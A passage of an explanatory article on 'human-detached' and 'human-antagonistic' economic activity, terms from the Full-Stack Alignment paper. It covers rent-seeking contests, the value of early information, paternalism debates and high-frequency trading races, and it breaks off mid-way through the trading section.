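# Human-detached and human-antagonistic economic activity

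## What the two terms mean and where they come from

Human-detached and human-antagonistic economic activity are two categories of business that earn money without serving people, unlike a bakery that sells bread to people who want it. Human-detached activity brings in revenue with little or no effect on human wellbeing. Suppose two trading firms each spend $3 million on a faster data link to act first on the same public news. The winner collects a profit that the loser would otherwise have collected, and everyone else is about as well off as if neither firm had bought a link. Now suppose the designers of a phone game tune its rewards so that players keep buying extra turns late into the night, and a month later most of those players wish they had never installed it. The game is human-antagonistic because its revenue comes from making customers worse off.

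The terms come from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on what people intend or value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces both in a short passage on the economy. The paper's main thesis is that AI systems and institutions should be aligned together, because an AI system that does exactly what a company wants can still do damage if the company's goals conflict with everyone else's. In the paper's example, a recommender system (software that chooses what each user sees) measures a person's wish for connection as engagement, the company measures it as daily active users, and the market measures it as quarterly revenue.

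Edelman and colleagues don't formally define either term. They give zero-sum financial speculation as an example of human-detached activity, and addictive products and manipulative social media as examples of human-antagonistic activity. They only imply a third class, by suggesting heavier taxes on the first two, which would require someone to identify "human-aligned transactions". They also claim that the importance of human beings to companies and countries has been "a brake on these trends". In calling them "trends", they assume that both kinds of activity have been growing, or would grow if nothing held them back, but they give no figure for either.

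As of October 2026, no other author seems to have adopted the two terms. Even *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, a plain-language companion from the Meaning Alignment Institute, where three of the lead authors work, does not use them. The most similar terms are in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which contrasts "symbiosis", where the goals of AI agents overlap with what people want, with "parasitism", where agents pursue proxy metrics unrelated to human benefit and take more resources than they return. Parasitism in this sense includes activity of both kinds, since an agent can waste resources without harming its customers. It also applies only to AI agents, whereas a casino that uses no computers could be human-antagonistic.

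### What the cited sources show

Edelman and colleagues cite five sources for their examples, three on speculation and two on addictive products and manipulative social media. None of the three on speculation tests whether it is zero-sum.

Two of them concern commodity futures, which are contracts to buy or sell goods such as wheat or oil at a fixed price on a later date. Such a contract is zero-sum in money, because before fees one side gains what the other loses, but it need not be zero-sum in welfare. A farmer who sells her harvest forward gives up the chance of a high price to avoid the risk of a ruinous one, and she may be glad of the bargain even in a year when the speculator on the other side profits. Whether speculation is human-detached therefore depends on how much of it relieves people of risks like hers, and on whether it makes prices more or less informative for people who grow,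 refine or burn the goods.

*Speculation and the Informational Efficiency of Commodity Futures Markets* (Bohl, Pütz and Sulewski, 2021) examines how speculation relates to the efficiency of prices. The 2019 working-paper version used weekly prices from 20 markets between 1986 and 2019 to test how far past price changes predicted later ones. If they do not, the variance of returns over several weeks should equal the one-week variance multiplied by the number of weeks, and the ratio of the two should be 1. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the less efficiently the market absorbs information. Bohl and colleagues compared that distance with two measures of speculation. The first was speculators' share of open contracts. The second was Working's T, an index of speculation beyond what hedgers (traders with a physical interest in the commodity) need. For example, if hedgers hold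 100 contracts to sell and 60 to buy, speculators have to supply a net 40 on the buying side. If they hold 60 to buy and 20 to sell, the surplus 20 gives an index of 1 + 20/160, or 1.125. The average index in the sample was 1.17.

In the simplest regressions, more speculation went with slightly more efficient prices. The link disappeared in regressions that controlled for volatility, trading activity, liquidity, and differences between markets and years. The paper concludes that speculators neither harm nor improve efficiency, which doesn't support the label "zero-sum" and, if anything, counts against the complaint usually behind it. *The impact of financialization on the efficiency of commodity futures markets*, by Bohl, Irwin and colleagues, covers 34 markets from 1999 to 2019 and finds that prices were more efficient where index traders, who buy commodities as an investment, were more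 active.

In *What is driving oil futures prices?*, Vansteenkiste (2011) modelled a market shared by traders with a physical stake in oil and traders with none, and fitted the model to data from January 1992 to April 2011. Up to 2004, supply and demand best explained price movements. After 2004 the market switched between regimes more often, and the most prominent was the "chartist" one, in which traders extrapolate from past prices. This supports the critics' view that speculation moved the oil price, but it does not show who gained or lost.

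Researchers disagree even about how much speculation affects oil prices. *Speculation in oil and gas prices in times of geopolitical risks* (Chiţu, Ferrari Minesso and Manu, 2024), a study for the European Central Bank, cites Vansteenkiste among academic work that finds no strong evidence for an important role of speculation, though this is hard to reconcile with her own abstract. In the study's own test, on weekly data from 2008 to 2022, the response of the oil price to a standard supply shock was 1.6 when speculative positions were small and about 1.8 when they were large, a difference well within the margin of error. The survey *The Role of Speculation in Oil Markets* covers six strands of research and likewise finds little support for speculation as an important driver of the spot price after 2003. By contrast, *Betting on black gold* (Breman and Storm, 2023) attributes 24 to 48 percent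 of the rise in the US crude price between October 2020 and June 2022, or roughly $18 to $36 a barrel, to excessive speculation. On balance, this work favours a limited role. But if Breman and Storm are right, speculation raised the price motorists paid for fuel, which would make it closer to antagonistic than detached.

The remaining finance source, Philippon's *Has the US Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?* (2015), covers the whole industry. It puts the annual cost of financial intermediation at 1.5 to 2 percent of the assets involved, without separating out speculation. An earlier draft (Philippon 2011) came closer to the label. Its abstract mentioned growth in trading "whose social value is difficult to assess", but the published abstract does not.

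On manipulative social media, Edelman and colleagues cite *Industrialized Disinformation* (2021), the Oxford Internet Institute's inventory of organised disinformation. Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard used news reports, earlier research, country case studies and expert consultations to count "cyber troops", meaning government and party actors who manipulate opinion online. They found cyber troops in 81 countries, up from 70 a year earlier. State actors worked with private contractors in 48 countries, up from 9 in 2017, and had spent almost $60 million on such firms since 2009. That total covers only confirmed contracts, and Bradshaw and colleagues suspect the true sum is much higher. The counts may also have risen partly because more journalists were looking for cyber troops.

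The inventory is good evidence that firms sell manipulation for profit. The buyers presumably get what they want, while the harm falls on a public that never agreed to the deal. The inventory is much weaker evidence about social media as a product. It covers the platforms partly as sellers of advertising, which earned almost $10 million from cyber troops' political advertisements, and partly as moderators, which announced the removal of more than 317,000 accounts and pages in under two years. A feed built to hold its users' attention would raise a separate problem even without cyber troops.

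The last source, Jeff Orlowski's Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020), fits the label better than the Oxford inventory because it deals with the design of the products, largely through interviews with people who used to work on them. Insiders can testify to what designers were trying to do, but their testimony can't establish how many users end up worse off, or by how much. Edelman and colleagues do cite a longer list of studies on compulsive scrolling, polarisation and mental health in their introduction, and the two terms are an aside in a paper about something else. Still, anyone who wants to use the terms for measurement has to find the evidence elsewhere.

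### Why the authors distrust revealed preference

An economist might first say of the phone game that the players chose it. Revealed preference is the inference that people value what they choose. For example, a player who pays $10 for extra turns must have expected at least $10 worth of benefit. The inference is useful because choices are observable and no official has to decide what is good for the player. But taken strictly, revealed preference implies that a product serves its customers as long as they keep coming back, so almost nothing would count as "antagonistic".

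Edelman and colleagues object that a choice mixes together everything that influenced it, including values, impulse, social pressure and addiction. Someone may put career before relationships out of ambition or because other people expect it, and the choice looks the same from outside. A man who opens an app forty times a day because he cannot stop leaves the same record as one who is organising flood relief. A company that reads only the record will serve both men more of the same, and cannot tell that it is hurting one of them.

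Economists have long known about this problem and have proposed repairs. Some discard choices that people make under distorting conditions such as addiction. Others "launder" preferences by correcting them for bias, or ask what preferences people would prefer to have. Edelman and colleagues reply that every repair needs a judgement from outside the theory, because someone must decide which conditions disqualify a choice and how much information is enough. A defender of preferences could answer that any alternative needs such a judgement too. Edelman and colleagues accept this, but want the judgement made openly so that people can contest it.

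They call their alternative "thick models of value". Philosophers call a concept like cruelty thick because it both describes and evaluates, whereas "bad" only evaluates. A thick model of value specifies what form a value must take, much as a grammar does for sentences, but leaves open which values people hold. It might admit only criteria that people regard as part of living well, which would exclude "acquiring wealth" because wealth is a means to other things. It might instead require a link to real social practices, a benefit that holds up across many points of view, or a demonstrable improvement on an earlier value. The paper's main worked example is a method that Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman developed in 2024. In interviews with a language model, participants considered how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. People who began with a position such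 as "don't do it, as the Bible says" arrived, on reflection, at considerations such as whether she could talk to mentors with more experience of life. Participants then judged which considerations were wiser than others in that situation, and 89 percent of a representative sample of Americans thought the process and its result were fair. This is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of question. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, so they are not yet a working tool for sorting purchases into the three classes.

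### Working definitions

Three questions turn the examples into usable definitions: who gives something up, who gains, and whether those who give something up would endorse the exchange on reflection. The first question has to cover time, attention and health as well as money. On a social network funded by advertising, the advertiser pays the money and may be content with the exchange, while the user gives up hours of their time.

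| Class | Who pays | Who gains | Would those who pay endorse it on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-aligned | The buyer or user | Both sides | Yes |
| Human-detached | The losers of a contest, and whoever bears its running costs | The winner, by about as much as the losers lose | They may accept their own part in it, but would prefer that nobody competed |
| Human-antagonistic | The buyer, the user or a bystander | The seller | No |

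In the opening example of human-detached activity, each trading firm had good reason to buy its link given that the other was buying one, and neither was tricked. Yet both would have been $3 million richer under a binding agreement not to buy the links. Regret in the phone game is different, because the player would take back her own decision whatever anyone else did.

These definitions depend mostly on the phrase "on reflection," which has the same difficulty that Edelman and colleagues find in laundered preferences. Reflection can go wrong, as when people condemn pleasures out of guilt or defend a habit because they have it. Asking people what they think on reflection is still worthwhile, since researchers can do so in surveys and experiments, and since the answer can at least be that a willing customer is worse off.

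The classes apply to activities, not to firms or industries. A trading company may post prices at which pension funds can deal at any moment and also race its rivals to trade on the same news. A video platform teaches one viewer to fix a tap and keeps another awake until three in the morning. Selling a bottle of wine is human-antagonistic when the buyer is dependent on alcohol, but not when the buyer is having friends to dinner. Adding up the revenues of technology or tobacco companies therefore does not measure the size of the human-antagonistic economy.

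### Five terms from economics

Suppose a player buys a month's pass for the phone game for $10, and the studio spends $4 on server hosting to provide it. The studio's *value added* is the value of what it produces minus the goods and services it buys from other firms, which here is $6. Wages and profit come out of that $6. Apart from taxes and subsidies on products, *gross domestic product* (GDP) is the sum of all producers' value added. If the hosting company buys nothing from other firms, its $4 is also value added, and the pass contributes $10 to GDP.

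The player would have paid up to $15 for the pass, $5 more than its price. That $5 is her *consumer surplus*. Her late nights also keep her flatmate awake, and he would pay $2 to avoid that. His lost sleep is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction. She also goes to work exhausted, which she did not think about when she bought the pass and would afterwards pay $7 to undo. Economists call this an *internality*, a cost that people impose on their later selves through lack of self-control or attention.

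Suppose finally that the studio makes $1 more than its staff and capital could have earned in their next best use. The player is $2 worse off (5 − 7) and the flatmate loses $2, so the purchase leaves the three together $3 worse off. If the internality were $1 instead of $7, the player would be $4 better off and the three together would be $3 better off. The purchase adds $10 to GDP in both cases, because the national accounts don't record the internality. By the working definitions, the pass is human-antagonistic in the first case and, apart from the cost to the flatmate, human-aligned in the second.

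The result is different for the two data links. The $6 million of equipment counts towards GDP as investment, and there is no internality because nobody's self-control failed. The classification depends on whether the race produces any surplus for people outside it. If faster reactions let ordinary investors trade more cheaply, those savings count towards that surplus, and large enough savings would make the race human-aligned.

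## How economists test whether an activity adds to welfare

Adam Smith, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), divided labour into productive and unproductive. Productive labour left behind something that its owner could keep or sell, such as a bolt of cloth. Unproductive labour, which included the work of footmen, judges, soldiers, doctors and opera singers, left nothing. Smith didn't think all these workers were useless. He was concerned with growth, and an employer who hires weavers has cloth to sell at the end of the year, while one who hires footmen has spent the money and has nothing to sell. Later economists dropped the distinction because it depended on whether the product was a physical object. By the end of the nineteenth century most of them traced value to what a product does for its buyer, so services could be as productive as goods. This was an improvement, but it made every business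 with willing customers look productive, and economists have since found several ways to argue that some are not.

### Rent-seeking and contests for a fixed prize

Suppose a government gives one firm the sole right to import bicycles, and the firm raises its price. People who still buy a bicycle pay $8 million more in total. Others go without and lose $1 million of consumer surplus. Until the 1960s, economists usually counted only the $1 million as a loss to society, because the $8 million had moved from the buyers to the firm.

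Monopolies and tariffs looked almost harmless by this method. Arnold Harberger estimated the loss from monopoly in the United States at about 0.1 percent of gross national product, according to Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*. In *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, Tullock (1967, reprinted 2008) began with the embarrassment these results caused and quoted a colleague's warning that someone would soon conclude that economics "has ceased to be important". In a later article, Tullock reproduced a table of seven estimates for monopolies and tariffs in different countries. Six were below 0.2 percent, and the largest, for British tariffs, was at most 1 percent.

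Tullock answered that the $8 million is a prize, and people spend money to win prizes. Theft is the clearest example. A stolen radio still works and has only changed hands, but burglars put time and tools into stealing, and householders buy locks to stop them. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, states the general principle that transfers become social costs when people use up real resources to capture them.

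Anne Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" in a 1974 study of import licences. She estimated the rents at about 7 percent of national income in India and, for import licences alone, about 15 percent of national product in Turkey. Where officials allocated licences by factory size, firms built factories they did not need. In 1982 Jagdish Bhagwati widened the idea to "directly unproductive profit-seeking", meaning any way of making money that yields no goods or services, directly or indirectly. His term covers both lobbying for a tariff and smuggling to evade one.

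How much of a prize do the contestants burn up? Let four firms compete for the bicycle licence by hiring lobbyists, and let each firm's chance of winning equal its share of the total spending. If one firm spends *x* and the other three together spend *Y*, its expected profit in millions of dollars is

8*x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*

The firm will spend more as long as an extra dollar adds more than a dollar to its expected winnings, so it stops where 8*Y*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. The firms are identical, so *Y* = 3*x* and *x* = 1.5. Each firm therefore spends $1.5 million for a one-in-four chance of winning $8 million, which leaves it an expected profit of $500,000. A firm that cut its budget to $1 million would save $500,000 but lose $545,000 in expected winnings, because its chance would fall from 25 to about 18 percent.

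The four firms spend a total of $6 million on a prize of $8 million. With *n* firms, the fraction of the prize spent is (*n* − 1)/*n*, so two firms would spend half of it and eight firms seven-eighths. If all four spent a tenth as much, each would have the same chance of winning, and $5.4 million worth of lobbyists' labor would be free for other work. Society loses the $6 million as well as the original $1 million, seven times what the older method would have counted. Under the working definitions, the lobbying race is human-detached. The monopoly itself is worse than human-detached for people who want bicycles, whichever firm wins it.

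The calculation assumes that the $6 million buys nothing useful. If the firms competed by designing better bicycles, buyers would benefit. If they bribed the minister, the bribe would be a transfer too, and the waste would come from people competing to be minister. The size of a prize is also a poor guide to what people spend on it. Recorded lobbying budgets are often tiny compared with the value of the favours at stake, a puzzle known as the Tullock paradox. Bhagwati pointed out that evading bad rules can raise welfare. A smuggler who undercuts the bicycle monopoly spends money on boats and bribes, but more people end up with bicycles.

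### Baumol and the rules of the game

Contest theory takes the contestants as given, but William Baumol asked why talented people enter such contests at all. In *Entrepreneurship*, Baumol (1990) defines entrepreneurs as people who find clever ways to increase their own wealth, power and prestige, and points out that this definition doesn't require them to be useful. They may invent things, which is productive, or find a new legal trick for diverting other people's income, which is unproductive. At worst they damage the economy, as ambitious men in the early Middle Ages did when they made their fortunes by private warfare. Baumol's central claim is that societies differ less in how many such people they have than in where those people put their effort, which depends on the "rules of the game", meaning the money and respect that each pursuit brings.

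Baumol's evidence is historical. A Roman of good family could honourably grow rich from land, moneylending or public office, but not from trade. Cicero, who was known for his honesty, came home from governing a province with 2.2 million sesterces in legitimate profit, more than three times what he once called a luxurious annual income. Freed slaves, who carried a stigma for life, handled most commerce. The Romans knew of the water mill but used it little. By the early fourteenth century, when industry had long offered better rewards, Paris had 68 mills along less than a mile of the Seine. Baumol does not regard this as proof, and says the growth of those centuries had other causes too.

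Baumol finds it more useful for policy to explain a lack of productive enterprise by a nation's rules than by a loss of enterprising spirit, because governments can change rules faster than character. His modern example is antitrust law. An American firm that wins a suit against a competitor can collect three times its damages. In Japan, when Baumol wrote, a firm needed permission from the Fair Trade Commission to sue at all, and rarely got it. A rule like this would reduce lawsuits in any country, though people often attribute the small number in Japan to national character. Sobel (2008), in *Testing Baumol*, compared US states and concluded that those with better institutions have more productive enterprise, though such a comparison can't easily show which came first.

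The typology's main weakness is that it is hard to apply. Baumol names lawsuits and corporate takeovers as likely outlets for unproductive talent, but says he does not mean that most of them are unproductive, since a takeover can remove bad managers and an antitrust suit can break up a cartel. He also does not claim that rent-seeking had grown. The border between unproductive and destructive activity is vague enough that *The substance of entrepreneurship and the entrepreneurship of substances* tries to redraw it using six classes, including "superfluous" and "erroneous" enterprise.

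Baumol's standard is also the economy's output, which is not the same as welfare. Someone who invents a cheaper way to make cigarettes is productive by that standard, whether or not the invention makes smokers better off.

### Information that only arrives earlier

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that people can spend too much on research, even though knowledge is useful. He distinguished discovery, such as learning whether a certain alloy is possible, from foreknowledge, such as learning today what next year's weather will be. Everyone will eventually learn what the weather was, but nobody will know about the alloy unless someone investigates.

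In his example, each farmer has 100 bushels of corn now and will harvest 200 next year if the weather is good or 80 if it is bad. The probability of good weather is 60 percent. Farmers can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim to one bushel that pays only in good weather costs 0.3 bushels today, and one that pays only in bad weather costs 0.5. Suppose one farmer secretly learns that the weather will be good. He sells claims on his 80 bad-weather bushels, which he knows are worthless, for 40 bushels of today's corn and uses that corn to buy 133 good-weather claims. Next year he has 333 bushels instead of 200. All the extra corn comes from his neighbours, because his knowledge does not increase the total harvest.

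If everybody received the forecast at once, the price of the good-weather claim would rise to 0.5, the price of the bad-weather claim would fall to zero, and each farmer would still harvest 200 bushels. The village as a whole should therefore pay nothing for the forecast, although any single farmer would pay a lot to be the only one who had it. Hirshleifer calls spending money to get it socially wasteful.

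The result changes once people can act on the news. Suppose each farmer can sow one bushel, either in a field that yields 2.5 bushels only in good weather or in one that yields 2.5 only in bad. At the old prices the bad-weather crop is worth more (1.25 bushels of today's corn against 0.75), so everyone sows that field. A public forecast of good weather would make them all switch, and they would grow more corn. A private forecast would not make the informed farmer switch, because he does better to sow the field he knows will fail and sell the crop in advance to someone who doesn't know. But he may publish the news after he has traded, because he profits when prices move, and the others can then still change their plans. So the social value of early information depends on whether it reaches people in time to change what they do.

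Joseph Stiglitz gave a simpler illustration in 1989. A $100 note falls beside each student in a lecture. If they all waited until the end, each would pick up one note and hear the whole lecture. But anyone who waits may lose the note to a neighbour, so they all grab one immediately, and each ends up with the same $100 but misses part of the lecture. Latency arbitrage, the race for which the two trading firms bought their data links, has the same structure.

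Stiglitz had earlier criticised Hirshleifer sharply, objecting in *Information and Capital Markets* (1981) that the neighbours in such a story are too easily fooled. They could refuse to trade, or notice that somebody suddenly wants good-weather claims and infer the forecast. And if two farmers had the forecast, they would bid against each other until the profit was gone. The waste Hirshleifer described therefore requires irrational uninformed traders and an informed trader with no competitor. Stiglitz (2014), in *Tapping the Brakes*, makes the point again with two people, one umbrella and an even chance of rain. Someone who secretly knows the weather will always come out ahead, unless the other person knows he has the forecast, because then his offer for the umbrella reveals it. This objection weakens Hirshleifer's theory more than its application to actual markets, because Stiglitz also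 thought that most stock market trading does arise from some investors' mistakes and other investors' efforts to profit from them.

People who simply disagree can waste money in the same way. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run and reveals which horse is fastest, which is worth $5 to society. An owner who is sure of his horse expects to win $90 in bets, too little to pay for the race alone. But several owners, each sure of his own horse, will willingly share the cost. An outsider can call this wasteful without knowing anything about horses, because on any owner's view the bets only move money around and the group ends up $95 poorer. Stiglitz favours a formal version of this reasoning, which Brunnermeier and colleagues call "belief-neutral". Under this test, a bet is inefficient if, whichever set of beliefs one adopts, forbidding it and compensating people could make everyone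 better off. The test doesn't count the enjoyment of a day at the races, which many people would pay for.

### Harm to the buyer

None of these arguments depends on doubting a willing customer's judgement, and many economists would accept that judgement. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026), for instance, proposes that an economy run entirely by AI should provide what people want "as indicated by the purchases that they make". The economist Diane Coyle argues in Social Europe's *How the market is betraying advanced economies* (2019) that relying on people's choices in this way is circular. Following Baumol, she notes that anyone who assumes people choose independently will conclude that their independent choices are best for them, but people in fact shape one another's tastes.

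Addiction is the hardest case for trusting the customer's judgement, but *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), by Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, defends that judgement even for addicts. In their model, each cigarette makes the next one more attractive and the smoker's later life worse. The smoker foresees both effects and smokes anyway, because the pleasure is worth it to him. If they are right, there is no internality, and only the harm to other people can justify a tax.

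If Becker and Murphy's theory is right, smokers who look ahead should cut down as soon as they learn that cigarettes will cost more next year. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found in 2001 that American smokers do cut down when a state has passed a tax increase that has not yet taken effect. But they also showed that smokers who look ahead and have poor self-control would do the same. If smokers do have poor self-control, the best tax is at least a dollar a pack higher than under Becker and Murphy's theory. The same sales records fit both a business that serves its customers and one that harms them, so an analyst needs other evidence to tell the two apart.

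In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to extend welfare economics to people who choose inconsistently. By their definition, one option is unambiguously better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. Circumstances are things like the hour or the wording of the offer, which affect her choice but not what she gets. If a player would pay at most $2 for the phone game's $10 monthly pass at noon but $15 at midnight, their method gives a range for the effect of buying it, from an $8 loss to a $5 gain.

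An analyst may narrow the range by excluding choices that rest on a misunderstanding. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of an American in London who looks left, sees an empty road and steps in front of a car. His choice to step out doesn't show that he wanted to be hit. It is much less clear which choice to exclude in the phone game. The player understands the pass equally well at both hours, so the analyst would have to show that the midnight choice was a mistake and not just the result of a different mood.

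Deception is easier to judge. A sale harms a buyer who would have refused it if she had known what the seller knew, and almost nobody defends such sales. In a survey of research on information in markets, Stiglitz and Kosenko report that fraud laws and disclosure rules can raise welfare when sellers spread disinformation. Disclosure does little, however, for people who already know the facts but can't stop buying.

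In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued that competition pushes firms to exploit their customers. Wherever people have a weakness that a seller can profit from, some seller will do so, and more scrupulous rivals will lose sales until they follow. For example, a bun shop that pipes the smell of cinnamon through an airport will outsell one that doesn't. This explains how human-antagonistic businesses could survive in a free market, but it doesn't help to identify them. Akerlof and Shiller define phishing as getting people to do what serves the phisher and not themselves, so applying the definition requires already knowing what serves people.

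### Sorting activities into the three classes

Together these tests give a rough key. "Third parties" in the table means everyone except the seller and the customer.

| Private gain | Effect on the customer | Effect on third parties | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller profits | Better off | No harm, or less harm than the seller and customer gain | Human-aligned |
| One contestant profits, but the contest eats up most of the prize | No customer, or one who is about as well off as before | Rivals lose roughly what the winner gains | Human-detached |
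| The seller profits | Worse off | Any | Human-antagonistic |
| The seller profits | Better off | More harm than the seller and customer gain | Human-antagonistic |

A business can lose sales without total welfare falling. When a better bakery opens, the old one loses sales, but its former customers gain at least as much from better or cheaper bread. Hirshleifer separates an invention's technological effects, which are improvements in what people can produce, from its pecuniary effects, which are shifts of wealth as prices change. Only the technological effects add to total welfare. The cotton gin, a machine that cleans raw cotton, had a technological effect because it saved labour. It also had a pecuniary effect because it made some land more valuable, and a speculator who bought that land before its price rose would have grown rich at the seller's expense.

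Most real businesses fall into more than one row. A homeowner can be right to buy insurance that costs more than she can expect to get back, because it pays out exactly when she has lost her house. If her $200,000 house has a one-in-a-hundred chance of burning down this year, a $2,400 premium is $400 more than her expected payout. Stiglitz distinguishes insurance from gambling on these grounds, since a gamble has nothing to do with the rest of the gambler's income. But the same insurer may spend heavily on luring the safest households away from a rival, which only moves risk from one firm to another, and may sell her a second policy for something the first already covers.

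As with the bottle of wine, how we classify a casino's sale depends on the buyer. A casino sells risk to people who didn't have it before. Stiglitz proved that people who dislike risk and judge the odds correctly will not gamble for money, but they may gamble for fun. A visitor who loses $60 on an evening that was worth $80 to her is $20 better off, while another customer may be losing his rent money because he can't stop.

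The main effects of a lawsuit often fall on people who are not parties to it. When an injured worker wins damages, other employers fit guards to their machines. When a firm sues to frighten off a cheaper competitor, the people who would have bought the cheaper product lose. If two companies are fighting over a fixed sum, each needs better lawyers because the other has them, as in the bicycle contest. Baumol mentions single legal battles that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

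Whether advertising adds to welfare also depends on its content. A notice that a bank has cut its mortgage rate saves borrowers money. If two cola companies double their advertising budgets and their market shares stay the same, neither company gains, though the extra spending may help fund television programmes. Turner, in *Is productivity growth becoming irrelevant?*, regards much branding and advertising as zero-sum in this sense. An advertisement that persuades people to buy a pill that doesn't work makes them worse off.

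### The charge of paternalism

Calling a purchase human-antagonistic overrules the judgment of the person who made it. John Stuart Mill objected to this kind of overruling in *On Liberty* (1859) because ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders also have a poor record of judging what harms others. Respectable opinion has at various times held that novels, jazz and comic books were ruining the people who enjoyed them, and a committee at the time would have classed each as harmful. Critics also tend to condemn the pleasures of people younger or poorer than themselves.

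Behavioural economists reply that buyers make predictable mistakes. Officials do too, and Edward Glaeser argued in 2006 that their mistakes are likely to be worse. A buyer has reason to correct her errors because she bears the consequences, while an official who misjudges a stranger's pleasures loses nothing. It is also cheaper for a company to win over a few officials than to mislead millions of customers. The taxes that Edelman and colleagues suggest to discourage rent-seeking would also create a new rent, because firms would compete for a favourable classification. If that classification were worth $8 million to each year's winner, contest theory implies that four firms would together spend $6 million a year lobbying for it.

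Robert Sugden objects more fundamentally that economists who correct people's choices seem to assume each of us has a perfectly rational inner self whose true preferences psychology distorts. He sees no evidence that this self exists. If the player wants the pass at midnight but not at noon, she may simply want different things at different times. If so, an economist who favors her noon preference is expressing his own taste. Some would add that even an official who judges correctly wrongs an adult by deciding for her, because making one's own mistakes is part of running one's own life.

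These objections are serious, but they apply only to willing and informed buyers. They don't apply to the lobbying race, where the contestants would welcome a truce, to the fraudulent pill, or to the sleep that the player's flatmate loses. A large part of the three-way classification would therefore remain valid even if no one could second-guess a customer's choices.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein answer the remaining part of the objection by arguing that some influence is unavoidable. The next video must either start automatically or wait for a tap, and that choice affects how long people watch. This is a good reason to choose defaults carefully, but a weak argument for taxes or bans. In 2003, Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed that regulators should prefer rules that help people who are making a mistake and do little harm to those who aren't. A cooling-off period for door-to-door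 sales is an example, since a customer who still wants the product after three days can keep it. Classification also doesn't have to lead to coercion, because an economist can report that most buyers of a product regret it without recommending any policy.

The best answer to Sugden is to let people judge for themselves whether their choices are mistakes. In a 2010 study, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance would go to charity unless they passed a nicotine test after six months. A smoker who was content with his habit would have no reason to sign up. About 11 percent of those offered the account did, and the group offered it was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the group that was not. Those who signed up had judged for themselves that smoking was a mistake. It is harder to tell what the other 89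 percent thought. They may have been happy to smoke, confident that they could stop without help, or unwilling to risk their savings because they expected to fail. Researchers have taken a similar approach to social media by paying people to deactivate their accounts and then measuring how much they want them back.

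## How high-speed traders make money and what others pay or gain

High-frequency trading (HFT) is a simpler case than smoking or social media because assessing it doesn't require judging customers' self-control. HFT firms buy and sell within fractions of a second, trading with investors and rival firms who all want the best price. The dispute is about what investors get from these firms, what they pay, and how much of that money the firms spend competing with one another.

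### The order book and two ways to profit from it

For each stock, an exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell, called an order book. Suppose the highest offer to buy a share is $100.00 and the lowest offer to sell one is $100.02. The 2-cent gap is the bid-ask spread. Offers stay in the book until somebody accepts them or their owners cancel them. An investor who wants shares at once sends an order to buy at $100.02, and the exchange's computer matches it with the lowest offer to sell. If two sellers ask the same price, the one who made the offer first trades first. The computer handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive.

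Market makers post both offers to buy and offers to sell. One that buys 1,000 shares from one customer at $100.00 and sells them to another at $100.02 earns $20, and neither customer has to wait for the other. The market maker's main risk is that the customer knows more than it does. If someone buys 1,000 shares at $100.02 just before the company announces excellent results and the price rises to $103, the market maker has sold them for $2,980 less than they are now worth. Economists call this adverse selection, and market makers widen their spreads, the gap between their buying and selling prices, to cover these losses.

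Latency arbitrage, which traders also call sniping, is trading against stale offers. An offer is stale when public news has changed the share's value and the offer's owner has not yet cancelled it. For example, when the price of a stock-index future jumps in Chicago, funds that hold the same shares are briefly too cheap elsewhere. The simplest case is one share that trades on two exchanges.

Suppose the two exchanges are 60 kilometres apart and both show the prices above. At exactly ten o'clock, a pension fund's large purchase uses up the cheaper offers on the first exchange, where the quotes move to $100.05 and $100.07. On the second exchange, a market maker is still offering 1,000 shares at $100.02. Light takes 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) to cover the distance through air and about 300 through glass fibre, so the fastest firms send signals through the air using microwave towers.

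| Microseconds after ten o'clock | What happens at the second exchange |
|---|---|
| 212 | Firm A's order to buy 1,000 shares at $100.02 arrives by microwave and succeeds |
| 219 | Firm B's identical order arrives by microwave and fails |
| 224 | The market maker's cancellation arrives too late |
| 305 | Firm C's order arrives by fibre and fails |

The midpoint of the new quotes is $100.06, so Firm A has gained 4 cents a share, or $40, and the market maker has lost $40. Firm A knew nothing that the others didn't know. It would have lost to Firm B if Firm B's equipment had been 8 microseconds faster.

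### Why investors pay for the race

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the exchange's rules for these races. The exchange treats time as continuous and handles messages one by one, so it must put one firm first even if several with the same equipment see the news at the same instant. That firm then profits from information that all of them had.

In their model, everyone can see what a share is worth, and that value sometimes jumps. Investors arrive at random and want to trade at once. A number of equally fast firms, *N*, choose between making a market and sniping. Let *I* be the number of investors who arrive each hour, *J* the number of jumps, *h* half the spread (the distance from the midpoint to either quote), and *L* the average loss when someone snipes a stale quote. The market maker earns *I* × *h* from investors. After each jump it tries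 to cancel while the other firms try to snipe, and it wins that race only one time in *N*. Its hourly profit is therefore

*Ih* − *JL*(*N* − 1)/*N*

while each sniper makes *JL*/*N*. If making a market paid better than sniping, a sniper would switch and offer a narrower spread. If it paid worse, the market maker would give up quoting and become a sniper. The spread settles where the two profits are equal, which gives

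*Ih* = *JL*

Suppose 75 investors an hour each trade 1,000 shares, and the value of a share jumps by 4 cents 25 times an hour. A sniper gains the jump minus the half-spread, *h*, on each share, so the condition is 75*h* = 25(4 − *h*), and *h* is 1 cent. Investors pay a total of $750 an hour, and the prize from sniping stale quotes is also $750 an hour. With five firms, the market maker loses four races in five, which costs it $600 of the $750 it earns from investors and leaves it $150. Each of the four snipers also makes $150.

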